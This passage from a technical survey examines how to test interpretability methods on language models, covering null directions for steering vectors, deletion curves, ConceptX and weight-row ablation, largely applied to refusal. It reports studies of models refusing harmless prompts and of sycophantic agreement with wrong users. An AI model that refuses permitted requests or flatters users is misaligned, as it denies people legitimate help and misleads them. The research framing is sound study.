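Two sets of random pictures would also produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained the concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new random batch each time. They then used a t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that replaces the assumed 0.5 with the scores of vectors trained to separate one random set from another.

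The t-test is much too lenient. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried it on two pairings that seem unrelated, colour with aprons and texture with great white sharks, and got a significant effect every time. They found that the test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. Averaging over hundreds of retrainings makes the standard error tiny, so a mean of 0.52 can differ significantly from 0.5 even if random vectors often score 0.3 or 0.7.

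Pfau and colleagues used a permutation test instead. They repeatedly shuffled the labels of the concept examples, trained a vector on each shuffled set, and counted how often these vectors scored at least as far from neutral as the real one. With 500 permutations and a correction for multiple tests, the false positives disappeared. Intuition is the only basis for calling the pairings unrelated, so a few of the original positives could have been real, but probably not all. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies another source of noise in TCAV, which counts each slope as 0 or 1 and ignores its size.

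### Three families of null directions

*SteerCheck* brings the permutation idea to steering. Its main experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and uses 128 pairs of examples at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Each pair contrasts an example that shows the desired behaviour with one that does not. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, the real direction is

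$$v = \frac{\bar d}{|\bar d|}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

This is a difference-in-means direction for paired data, rescaled to length one. *SteerCheck* compares it with 320 draws from each of three families:

- Isotropic directions, $z/|z|$ with $z \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$, can point anywhere in activation space with equal probability.
- Subspace directions, $Ua/|Ua|$ with $a \sim \mathcal N(0, I_8)$, combine the eight directions along which the activations vary most, which are the columns of $U$.
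- Sign-randomised directions, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i d_i$ with each $\varepsilon_i$ set to $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin toss, come from the real pairs with the labels swapped in about half of them.

The strength of each push also has to be comparable. *SteerCheck* adjusts the coefficient $c$ of every vector until steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated, neutral prompts by the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of about 0.1. For small pushes this divergence is roughly

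$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's output is to a change in each direction. Two vectors of the same length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$. A random vector of the right length may therefore barely disturb the model, which would make it an easy opponent.

The real direction raised the score, the logit difference between the two answers, by 4.23. The table shows the results for the null directions. The p-values are corrected for testing against three families of null directions, and the significance threshold was 0.01.

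| Null family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that matched the real effect | Corrected p-value | Typical cosine with the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

The concept direction beat every isotropic and subspace draw but narrowly failed against the relabelled directions. Against all three families, it also failed a stricter test that required the effect to hold on the items where steering worked worst. On seven of the 128 items, the score moved the wrong way by at least 1.5. *SteerCheck* did not establish how large an effect the stricter test could detect, so this failure is weak evidence against the direction.

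A direction that makes the model continue English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a direction for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of them still passed when the test allowed for small violations of its main assumption, that swapping the labels within a pair would make no difference if the concept were absent.

On 1,024 new factual claims, the sycophancy direction shifted the score as intended in Qwen3-14B, but directions built in the same way failed to do so in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any of the three models. In another experiment, the user was sometimes wrong and sometimes right. Steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong and lowered it when the user was right in three of four comparisons, which would be expected if the vector simply made the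 model contradict people. Beating a null direction shows that a direction matters, but not that its label is correct. For example, a "harmfulness" vector could beat every random vector and still represent a general reluctance to help.

### Alignment leakage

The relabelled directions are hard to outperform because some are very similar to the real one. All four draws that matched the real direction's effect had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with that direction. *SteerCheck* calls this alignment leakage.

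Suppose that each pair difference is a common signal $m$ plus independent noise, $d_i = m + e_i$, where the noise has total size $s$ and is spread over many dimensions. With enough pairs, the noise averages out and the real direction points along $m$. After random sign flips, the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i d_i \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i\Big)\, m \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varepsilon_i e_i .$$

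The plus and minus signs rarely balance exactly. Their average is about $z/\sqrt n$, where $z$ is a standard normal number, so a piece of $m$ with length $|z||m|/\sqrt n$ survives. The noise term has length of about $s/\sqrt n$. Both terms shrink at the same rate, and when one rescales the vector to length one, $\sqrt n$ cancels:

$$|\cos| \approx \frac{|z|\,|m|}{\sqrt{z^2|m|^2 + s^2}} .$$

If $|m| = s$, a relabelled direction with $z = 1$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt 2$, or 0.71, with the real one, whether there are 100 pairs or 100,000. About 28% of relabelled directions then have a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one, close to the 25% that *SteerCheck* measured. By contrast, an isotropic direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016.

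The clearer the concept, the larger $|m|$ is relative to $s$, and the closer every relabelled direction comes to either $v$ or $-v$. In the limit, half the null draws are the real direction, so even a perfect concept direction gets a p-value of about 0.5. Leaving the null vectors at their original length does not fix this, because they would be shorter than the real vector by a factor of about $\sqrt n$ and would score lower for that reason alone.

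*SteerCheck* gives a simple estimate of the leakage,

$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i\,(d_i \cdot v)}{\text{rms}_i\,|d_i|},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. $A$ is close to 1 when the pair differences all lie along the same line. It needs only the stored activations, and it predicted the simulated spread of the cosines well across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour ($r = 0.98$). The typical cosine was never below 0.44. The leakage was generally worse for compliance with benign requests, the behaviour in the set closest to over-refusal, where it ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. Refusal directions usually come from unpaired prompts, and shuffling their labels leaks in the same way. But unrelated prompts differ in many respects besides harmfulness, which makes $s$ larger, so the leakage should be milder.

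A p-value from sign-randomised directions remains valid if the assumption about swapped labels holds, but it cannot distinguish the real direction from very similar alternatives. *SteerCheck* therefore recommends publishing $A$ and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. One could also give exactly half the pairs each sign, which removes $m$ completely in the example above. *SteerCheck* used a balanced design of this kind for its French and toxicity directions but did not measure its leakage. Under this design, the real labelling could not itself be drawn, so the test loses its exact justification. Another option for refusal, based on TCAV's random-against-random vectors, is to take the difference between the average activations of two random sets of harmless requests. This vector is computed in the same way as the real direction but has no harmfulness signal to leak.

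*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a much broader test, covering 109 steering settings across four chat models and seven behaviours, including refusal, with 20 draws from each kind of null. The mean effect of every null was close to zero. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the null in 96% of settings for random vectors of the same length, 84% for random vectors matched on KL divergence, and 72% for relabelled directions. Raj presents the KL-matched control as the strongest, but the relabelled directions were the hardest to beat. Leakage also explains this result. The relabelled directions' cosines with the real direction are positive as often as negative, so their effects average out to nearly nothing, while individual draws can still have large effects. Because a null mean near zero doesn't rule out large individual effects, the comparison should use the whole distribution.

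Directions that are only partly aligned with the real one can still have most of its effect. When *SteerCheck* grouped all 960 null directions by their cosine with the real direction, those near 0.30 had 73% of the real effect on average, and those near 0.49 had 85%. KL matching probably contributes, because it allows a larger coefficient when the rest of a vector hardly affects the output, and this restores much of the push along $v$. The result fits experiments that add orthogonal vectors to a steering vector. It also means that a direction that beats all isotropic draws may still have many effective neighbours. Reversing the real direction changed the score by −3.90, so the sign does matter. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and nobody has yet measured the same curve for refusal.

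### The null effect is not zero

Steering with random vectors can change how often a model refuses, so the effect of a concept direction has to be compared with the effect of random vectors rather than with zero. In Kazei's experiments on factual questions, random vectors turned 3 to 20% of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers into refusals, while the real direction turned 30 to 40%. The difference was clearest at the lower steering strength, where random vectors turned 3 to 7% into refusals and the real direction turned 30%.

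*SteerCheck*'s isotropic directions had on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect. Disturbing the model in almost any direction must have pushed the score the same way, because effects from accidental alignment would cancel out, as a random direction is as likely to point away from the concept as towards it. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, found that the margin over random directions also depends on the task. Steering sentence-embedding models along the true direction reduced a classifier's accuracy 10.8 times as much as random steering on synthetic sentences about sentiment, but only 1.3 times as much on a harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

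A control direction sometimes has the opposite effect to the real one. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) steered three vision-language models towards declining questions that an image cannot answer. They compared the real direction with a random vector and with one built from shuffled labels, keeping the mix of question types the same. Under the two instructions where they ran these controls, the real direction raised the refusal rate by 4 to 10 percentage points over no steering, and by 5 to 12 points over the controls. The control therefore slightly lowered the rate in nearly every comparison, so measuring against the unsteered model understated the real direction's advantage over the controls.

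Random changes can also have no effect. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), setting 250 selected features of Gemma 2 9B to their average values for one category of prompts made the model refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions, such as how to learn Spanish. A second selection produced 7 refusals, while random features changed by the same amount produced none in 150 attempts. Plainly harmless questions are probably far from the point where the model refuses, so random changes rarely cause a refusal, and borderline requests would be a harder test.

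### What to match, and how to compute a p-value

A fair null direction should have the same length as the real one and differ only in where it points. It helps to report that length as a fraction of the activation's length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the same coefficient applied to raw difference vectors amounted to 12 to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the Qwen3 model. Larger models seemed easier to steer in those raw units, but the trend was no longer detectable once the researchers corrected the units and chose the layer and strength on separate data.

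The null directions must also be tested at the same layer as the real one, because a push of a given length has different effects at different layers. Tests of weight rows use random rows from the same layer for the same reason. Researchers often choose the layer and strength that work best for the real direction, as Du and colleagues did with layer and token position. Testing the null directions only at that setting gives the real one an unfair advantage. To avoid this, researchers can choose the setting on some prompts and measure the effect on others, as Wu and colleagues and Raj did, or repeat the whole search for every null direction.

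Directions of equal length can damage the model's fluency by different amounts. Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering grows with strength at first, then declines as the output deteriorates. Matching the KL divergence on neutral prompts is the most direct remedy, but it sometimes fails. For Mistral 7B, Raj found a suitable strength for only 82% of the random directions.

Ablation tests need a different way of matching random directions to the concept direction. Removing a random direction from a vector with 4,096 entries removes on average only $1/4096$ of its squared length, so it hardly affects the model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing concept directions reduced the separation between two classes by 66% on average, about 2,550 times the median for random directions. The ratio is so large mainly because removing random directions did almost nothing.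 A stricter null would remove directions that carry as much of the activation as the concept direction does, such as directions from the subspace family.

After matching, the p-value comes from the same count as for random models, with null directions in place of null models. If 12 of 999 null directions raise refusals on the same harmless requests at least as much as the real direction does, $p = (1 + 12)/(999 + 1) = 0.013$. In *SteerCheck*, four of the 320 sign-randomised draws matched the real effect, so $p = 5/321 = 0.016$.

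Many studies use too few draws to reach a small $p$. Suresh and colleagues tested one vector of each kind per model, so their smallest possible $p$ was $1/2$. The 150 attempts in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* used three random sets of features, for a minimum of $1/4$. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, for a minimum of $1/6$, and Raj used 20 draws, for a minimum of 0.048. Testing against three families at the 1% level requires at least 299 draws from each, because the correction multiplies the smallest $p$ by three.

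Drawing more null directions does not make up for having too few prompts. With 16 harmless requests, the refusal rate can only move in steps of about 6 percentage points, and many null directions will tie with the real one. The p-value also applies only to the score used to compute it. Raj's null comparisons used multiple-choice answers. When the same models wrote full responses, their average refusal rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.51 with steering towards refusal, slightly below the 2.62 without steering.

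## Changing the prompt

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who can send a model prompts can test word scores. If "bomb" has the highest score in a refused request, removing it should make refusal much less likely, while removing a low-scoring word should change little. However, removing a word creates a different and often unnatural prompt, which makes the result harder to interpret.

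### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) proposed two measures of this kind for image classifiers, arguing that human judgements of a saliency map cannot establish whether the map shows the true cause of a decision. Deletion removes pixels from highest score to lowest and tracks the probability of the class. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, so with a faithful map the probability rises quickly and the area is large.

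The same procedure works on words. Suppose we remove only "steps", "build" and "bomb" from the request "List the steps required to build a bomb", and two methods rank these words in opposite orders. The table shows invented refusal probabilities as we remove the words.

| Words removed | Order: "bomb", "build", "steps" | Order: "steps", "build", "bomb" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
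| 2 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Area under the curve | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The area is the average of the means of neighbouring values, so the first area is $(0.47 + 0.03 + 0.02)/3$. The insertion curve for the first ranking requires no new measurements, because adding "bomb", "build" and "steps" in turn produces the prompts in the last column from bottom to top. The area under this insertion curve is therefore 0.62.

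The null test is a random deletion order. If the refusal probability is 0.03 with only "build" left and 0.60 with "steps" and "bomb" left, the six possible orders have an average deletion area of 0.39. The first ranking does much better than that, but a random ranking would do about as well one time in three, because two of the six orders begin with "bomb" and both have areas below 0.18. A single short prompt is therefore weak evidence. Methods that score words by deleting them also have an advantage, because the test partly repeats their measurement.

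Deletion curves use only the order of the scores and ignore their size. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a measure called infidelity that uses both. For a random change $I$ to the input $x$ and scores $\phi$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared gap between the drop that the scores predict and the actual drop. The Shapley values computed earlier for this request were 0.72 for "bomb" and 0.16 for "build". Removing "bomb" actually lowers the refusal probability by 0.86 and removing "build" lowers it by 0.30, so both predictions are too low by 0.14. Removing both words lowers it by 0.88, exactly as predicted. No pair of scores that simply add up could get all three right.

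### Prompts with holes

The main objection to these curves is that the altered inputs are off-distribution. A chat model seldom receives "List the … required to … a bomb", and its response may depend more on the presence of gaps than on which words are missing. It might stop refusing because the prompt no longer reads as a request. It might also reply "I'm sorry, but your message seems incomplete", which a score based on the opening words would count as a refusal. Comparing with random removal helps, since removing random words also damages the prompt, but removing "build" usually does more damage than removing "the".

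*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason. Deletion starts from the real input and stays close to it at first, whereas insertion starts from something arbitrary, such as a black image. Insertion also tends to give better scores to spread-out maps and deletion to sharp ones, so the two can rank methods differently. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) goes further and argues that the altered texts should be in distribution.

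One way to achieve this is to train the model on damaged inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a larger drop in accuracy than after random removal means that the missing pixels carried information. On artificial data, the retrained models lost no accuracy until the removal reached the informative inputs.

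ROAR can give misleading results when inputs are redundant, because accuracy may not drop until all of them are gone. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore made the procedure recursive. They masked some of the top-scoring words, retrained the model, computed new scores and masked more. If a request contains both "bomb" and "explosives", the original model might rely on "bomb" alone. Once that word is masked, the retrained model can rely on "explosives", and the new scores should reflect this. Across eight datasets and two types of language model, the faithfulness of each of the four scoring methods depended on both the model and the task. A good result for SHAP on one chat model is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

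*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of newly trained models, so it reveals more about which features of the dataset are informative than about which features the original model uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry the attribution maps are.

### Retraining a model that refuses

The amount of retraining alone nearly rules out ROAR for a large chat model. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. That was too many to train on ImageNet, a large image collection, so the test used the much smaller CIFAR-10. Comparing three word-scoring methods and a random ranking at five levels with three runs each would take 60 rounds of safety training.

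Even with unlimited computing power, retraining would change the behaviour under study. Safety training teaches a model which requests to refuse. If "bomb" is removed from the harmful training requests but the target responses are still refusals, the model will learn to refuse based on whatever is left, perhaps the pattern of gaps where words were removed. Its refusals would then be poor evidence about the original model.

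Refusal is very sensitive to such changes. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version of the data, the responses to the harmful requests opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons. Another version kept only the reasons. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts after training on the first version and 71% after training on the second. Both fine-tuned models complied with just 2% of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

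In a further experiment, Kim and Kim kept the stock refusal only for the roughly 51 training requests that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88%. For "money" the share fell from 60% to 36%, but models trained on the other four keywords also answered only 42% of the "money" prompts, so only 6 points of the drop, or three prompts out of 50, were specific to that keyword. A few dozen examples can apparently make a model refuse more harmless prompts that contain the chosen keyword, and more that contain words nobody targeted.

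*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining, and so most of the computation, by fine-tuning a model once on partly masked text. The model then treats masked inputs as normal, so one can run the recursive test on it, checking at every step that the input is still in distribution. However, the results apply to the fine-tuned model, so for refusal the test would be useful mainly to a developer willing to deploy that version.

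### Trigger words chosen by people

Researchers studying refusal have mostly compared word scores with the words that people expect to matter. In the test by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, three scoring methods matched the marked trigger words with accuracies of 0.71 to 0.82, and SHAP scored highest. This agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the marked words are the same for every model, while a faithful explanation has to vary with the model it explains.

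There were also few false refusals to explain. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts. If that figure covers all 340 in the benchmark, the model refused about 29. The accuracies therefore either were calculated from few false refusals or include prompts that the model answered, where no word caused a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues then used the words SHAP identified in an intervention. Three adjustments based on these words raised compliance with harmless prompts to between 93.0% and 98.7%, and compliance with unsafe ones from 68.5% to between 70.0% and 71.5%. This is closer to a test of faithfulness because it measures the model's behavior. But they did not compare these adjustments with ones based on randomly chosen words, so the gains may have come from the adjustments themselves and not from the specific words SHAP identified.

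Kim and Kim instead scored words by their effect on the model, but relied on human judgement to interpret the scores. They replaced one word's vector at a time with a neutral one and measured the change in the entropy of the first token, which is the model's uncertainty about how to begin. Three different neutral vectors gave nearly identical trends, so the choice of replacement mattered little. For the model trained on reasons alone, they judged the influential words meaningful in 78 of 79 harmless prompts. For the model trained with stock refusals, they judged them meaningful in only 7 of the 79, and in 48 the words merely sounded risky.

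That contrast is large, but it measures a change in entropy, which can stay the same even when the probability of refusal changes. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.95, and with probability 0.05 after a word is removed. If refusing and answering each have a single opening token, the entropy is the same in both cases, so the word scores zero even though it almost completely determines whether the model refuses.

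### "Okay" against "Sorry"

For reasoning models, which tend to begin with "Okay" even when they go on to refuse, Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain a contrast between two openings. The target was

$$\text{logit}(\text{Okay}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sorry}),$$

where a logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. For ordinary chat models from the same families, they reversed the sign.

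For a request for a detailed bomb tutorial, most of the attribution in the reasoning model went to "Write", "detailed", "tutorial" and a line break, and "bomb" received much less than in the chat model. Averaged over a benchmark of harmful requests, the highest-scoring instruction or formatting word scored 3.3 to 3.5 times as high as the highest-scoring harmful word in reasoning models, and 1.9 to 2.2 times as high in chat models. The first harmful word still ranked higher in reasoning models, at about fourth, than in chat models, where it ranked between fifth and sixth. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models detect the harmful word early but prioritize following the instruction.

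The scores do not support the first half of that conclusion. Under this target, a positive score for "bomb" in a reasoning model means that the word pushed the model towards "Okay". A high rank could show that the word was influential, but not that the model recognised a danger. The ratio was also nearly the same for responses that ended in refusal (3.28) and in harmful text (3.50), so it explains the shared opening better than the outcome. Yang and colleagues did not test the scores by deleting words or compare them with random scores. A simple check would be to remove "detailed" and "tutorial" and see whether the preference for "Okay" falls more than it does after removing other words.

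### ConceptX

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) avoids the first-token problem by scoring whole responses. In its method, ConceptX, "concepts" are content words in the prompt, unlike the concept directions discussed so far. They are mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with many links in ConceptNet, a large graph of general knowledge.

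ConceptX generates a response to the prompt with each concept left out in turn, and usually also to a random sample of other combinations. A separate model $E$ turns each response into a vector that reflects its meaning. For a set $S$ of concepts left in place, with response $y(S)$, the value is the cosine similarity to a target text $t$, normally the original response:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(E(y(S)),\, E(t)\big).$$

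A concept's score is the average of $v$ over the sampled prompts that contain it, minus the average over those that do not. This is simpler than exact Shapley weighting but follows the same idea. The target can also be a reference text or an aspect such as "harmful". Similarity of meaning is a weak measure for refusals because it includes similarity of topic, so a refusal that discusses bombs may score fairly close to an answer about them.

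The three variants differ in how they handle the concepts left out. The first deletes them, which leaves gaps in the sentence. The second replaces them with neutral words chosen by GPT-4o mini, so that "Describe the ideal qualities of a leader in a team" becomes roughly "Mention the ideal aspects of an individual in a group". The third replaces them with antonyms from ConceptNet, or with a random word if there is no antonym. Replacement keeps the grammar intact, but neutral words are hard to find. In one published example, the neutral replacement for "dumb" is "silly". Since this swap hardly changes the meaning, "dumb" would get a low score however much the model relied on it.

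To test faithfulness, Amara and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring fraction $\tau$ of the words, replace the rest with ellipses and compare the new response with the original:

$$\text{SimFid}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(y(m^\tau(x_i))),\, E(t_i)\big).$$

Here $m^\tau(x_i)$ is the shortened version of prompt $x_i$, and $t_i$ is the original response. This is an insertion curve for whole responses. On three models, ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores every token. ConceptX did clearly better once more than half of the words remained.

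The prompts for this test were mainly ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as "Explain the process of mitosis in 200 words". Film reviews and questions meant to elicit gender stereotypes gave similar results, but none of this measures faithfulness to refusal or harmful output. The ellipses also bring back the off-distribution problem that replacement was meant to solve. The random baseline draws from all the words, including "the" and "of", so part of the advantage may come from choosing content words. A fairer baseline would rank content words first, in random order.

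The safety experiment used 1,113 prompts from the attack section of the Salad-Bench benchmark. Amara and colleagues removed the highest-scoring word from each prompt, and a separate model classified Mistral-7B's response as safe or unsafe.

| Change to the prompt | Share of unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.463 |
| Remove a random word | 0.383 |
| Remove TokenSHAP's top word | 0.312 |
| Remove ConceptX's top word (neutral variant) | 0.281 |
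| Remove ConceptX's top word (deletion variant) | 0.242 |
| Remove the word GPT-4o mini blames | 0.233 |
| Add a reminder to be responsible | 0.223 |

The fall from 0.463 to 0.242 shows that the edits are useful, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because removing the most harmful word also makes the request less harmful. The model is then responding to a different request, so its safer response does not explain why it failed to refuse the original. Removing a random word produces over a third of the same fall. Replacing ConceptX's top word with an antonym worked less well (0.308) than removing it, and Amara and colleagues suggest that removal disrupts the sentence's structure and meaning more. If so, some of the benefit comes from damaging the prompt.

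The clearest sign that this test measures something other than faithfulness is the result for GPT-4o mini, which chose words by reading the prompts, without examining Mistral-7B, and did slightly better than ConceptX. It also won by a wide margin in an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, where a separate classifier judged the edited sentences. An explainer can score well by understanding the text, without any information about the model, so a high score cannot establish faithfulness.

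The gender experiment involves a similar confusion. ConceptX ranked "man" or "woman" among the two most important words in over half of the prompts, compared with under 10% for TokenSHAP, and Amara and colleagues count this as a success for ConceptX. But when ConceptX gave these words lower scores in GPT-4o mini, the researchers took that as a sign that the model is less biased. Without separate evidence of what the models rely on, a low score could reflect either a poor method or an unbiased model.

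### Prompts that differ in one concept

A matched counterfactual prompt avoids holes and also specifies the comparison. Instead of asking how important "bomb" is, one asks what happens when a particular concept changes from $c$ to $c'$ and everything else stays the same:

$$\Delta = f(x_{c'}) - f(x_c).$$

The effect of changing a concept in the prompt depends on what replaces it. Changing "bomb" to "cake" should nearly eliminate refusals, but changing it to "grenade" should have little effect. A single importance score doesn't show this difference, and if the replacement only has to be "neutral", another model chooses it.

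Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* around such pairs. People edited restaurant reviews to change what they said about one concept, such as the food or the service, while leaving the rest alone. The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions is an estimate of the concept's causal effect on that model, and researchers can measure how far an explanation's estimate is from it. Matton (2025) applied the idea to the explanations that models give of their own answers, using a language model to edit the questions.

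For refusal, the most useful prompt pairs separate a suspicious word from a harmful meaning. Yuan and colleagues turned a harmless prompt about how to "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights" into an unsafe one about how to "strangle a person". A model might refuse the first with probability 0.10, the second with probability 0.95, and a request to "untangle" the lights with probability 0.01. The harmful target would then add 0.85 to the probability of refusal, and the violent verb only 0.09. If the model refused both "strangle" prompts equally often, the verb would be the better explanation. Deleting "strangle" from the unsafe prompt could not show which explanation is right, because it removes the suspicious word and most of the harmful meaning together.

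Such pairs are hard to write. Yang and colleagues had a language model turn harmful requests into harmless ones with as few changes as possible. In one of their examples, "make a bomb" became "build a model", which changes the verb as well as the object. Isolating harmfulness also requires many pairs on different topics, as it does with difference-in-means directions.

Integrated gradients can use a counterfactual prompt as the baseline, but when the two prompts differ in only one word, that word's score is just the measured effect of the edit. Every shared word has $x_i = x_i'$ and scores zero, so "bomb" receives the whole difference in the model's output between the bomb and cake requests. A better test would compute word scores in the usual way and check whether they predict the effects of edits across many pairs. Yuan and colleagues used their pairs only to check that the models worked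 properly, and Yang and colleagues used theirs to search for important attention heads. Neither group used its pairs to test word scores, although both sets would be suitable.

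## Changing components inside the model

Researchers can test an explanation based on words in the prompt by changing the prompt. When an explanation is based on a direction, a feature or a set of weights, they change that component instead, as Arditi and colleagues did with the single direction they found to mediate refusal. Three later studies apply such tests to rows of weights, SAE features, and the connections between a model's layers.

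### Removing rows of weights

Most of a model's weights are in matrices that compute $y = Wx + b$. Row $i$ of $W$ produces one output number, $y_i$. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows. Eswar and colleagues test methods for ranking these rows by setting selected rows, and their entries in $b$, to zero. Unlike the remove-and-retrain tests for inputs, this involves no further training, so the results describe the original model, though in a damaged state.

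The first experiment does not involve refusal. It adapts deletion curves to rows, and measures the damage by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the model's average loss per token on ordinary text. One edited model loses the $k$% of rows that a method ranks lowest (least-relevant-first), and another loses the $k$% it ranks highest (most-relevant-first). The validity gap is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{PPL}_{\text{most}}(k) - \text{PPL}_{\text{least}}(k).$$

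A faithful ranking should give a large positive gap, because the model can do without the lowest rows but not the highest.

The methods include two simple statistics. Mean activation is the average size of a row's output, and Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. The other methods are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and a consensus that averages the ranks from those two. LRP passes an output score backwards through the network and divides it among the components. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows removed. Stability is the Spearman rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and from 128. The last column is the natural log of the ratio of the two perplexities, which equals the difference in average loss.

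| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, lowest rows removed | Perplexity, highest rows removed | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million | 9.6 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million | 10.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million | 9.2 |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |

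Apart from the random ranking, the two most stable rankings were the least valid. A stable ranking is one that barely depends on the sample of text. Ranking the rows by their position in the matrix, for example, would be perfectly stable but would give no information about the model. Getting the same answer on new data is therefore no evidence that a method is faithful.

The validity gap is a poor summary because perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so the gap depends almost entirely on how badly the second model is damaged. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gap for mean activation is 1.67 million, twice that for integrated gradients. Yet removing the rows that mean activation supposedly identifies as unimportant raises perplexity to about 94,000, compared with 603 for integrated gradients. The difference in loss ranks the two methods correctly, at 2.9 for mean activation and 7.2 for integrated gradients.

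Even with the better rankings, removing rows at this level does a lot of damage. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 0.67 on eight standard tasks. Removing the 30% of rows that LRP ranks lowest reduces accuracy to 0.29, no better than with mean activation. When only 10% of rows are removed, accuracy is 0.58 with integrated gradients but 0.33 with LRP.

A method can also do well by choosing the right layers, without identifying which rows matter within them. To check this, Eswar and colleagues use layer-matched controls, which remove the same number of rows from each layer but choose them at random. They compare these controls with the consensus ranking, which easily beats them, but comparing each method with its own control is more revealing. Removing random rows from the layers LRP selects from most gives a perplexity of 459, which is better than the 830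 for the rows LRP selects. The control also does better in Qwen3-8B, with 649 against 724 for LRP. LRP's ability to find dispensable rows in these two models therefore seems to come from its choice of layers. Integrated gradients do identify individual rows, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for their control.

Removing rows puts the model in an off-distribution state, but Eswar and colleagues argue that this cannot explain their results. One of their reasons is that they remove the same number of rows in both conditions, so any general disruption cancels out when they subtract one perplexity from the other. That would hold if the disruption added the same amount to both perplexities, which is unlikely because perplexity is on an exponential scale. Their better evidence is that random rows produce no such gap in favour of the higher-ranked rows.

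### Rows that hold back refusal

To find rows connected with refusal, the second experiment needs a different score. For each prompt $x$, it uses the margin

$$m(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in R}\, z_t(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in C}\, z_t(x),$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ at the end of the prompt, $R$ contains the first tokens of refusals, such as "Unfortunately", and $C$ contains the first tokens of compliant answers, such as "Sure". An attribution method then assigns each row a signed contribution $\rho_i(x)$ to this margin. A negative contribution means that the row pushes the model towards complying. The average push over a set of prompts $D$ is

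$$c_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\max(-\rho_i(x),\, 0)\big].$$

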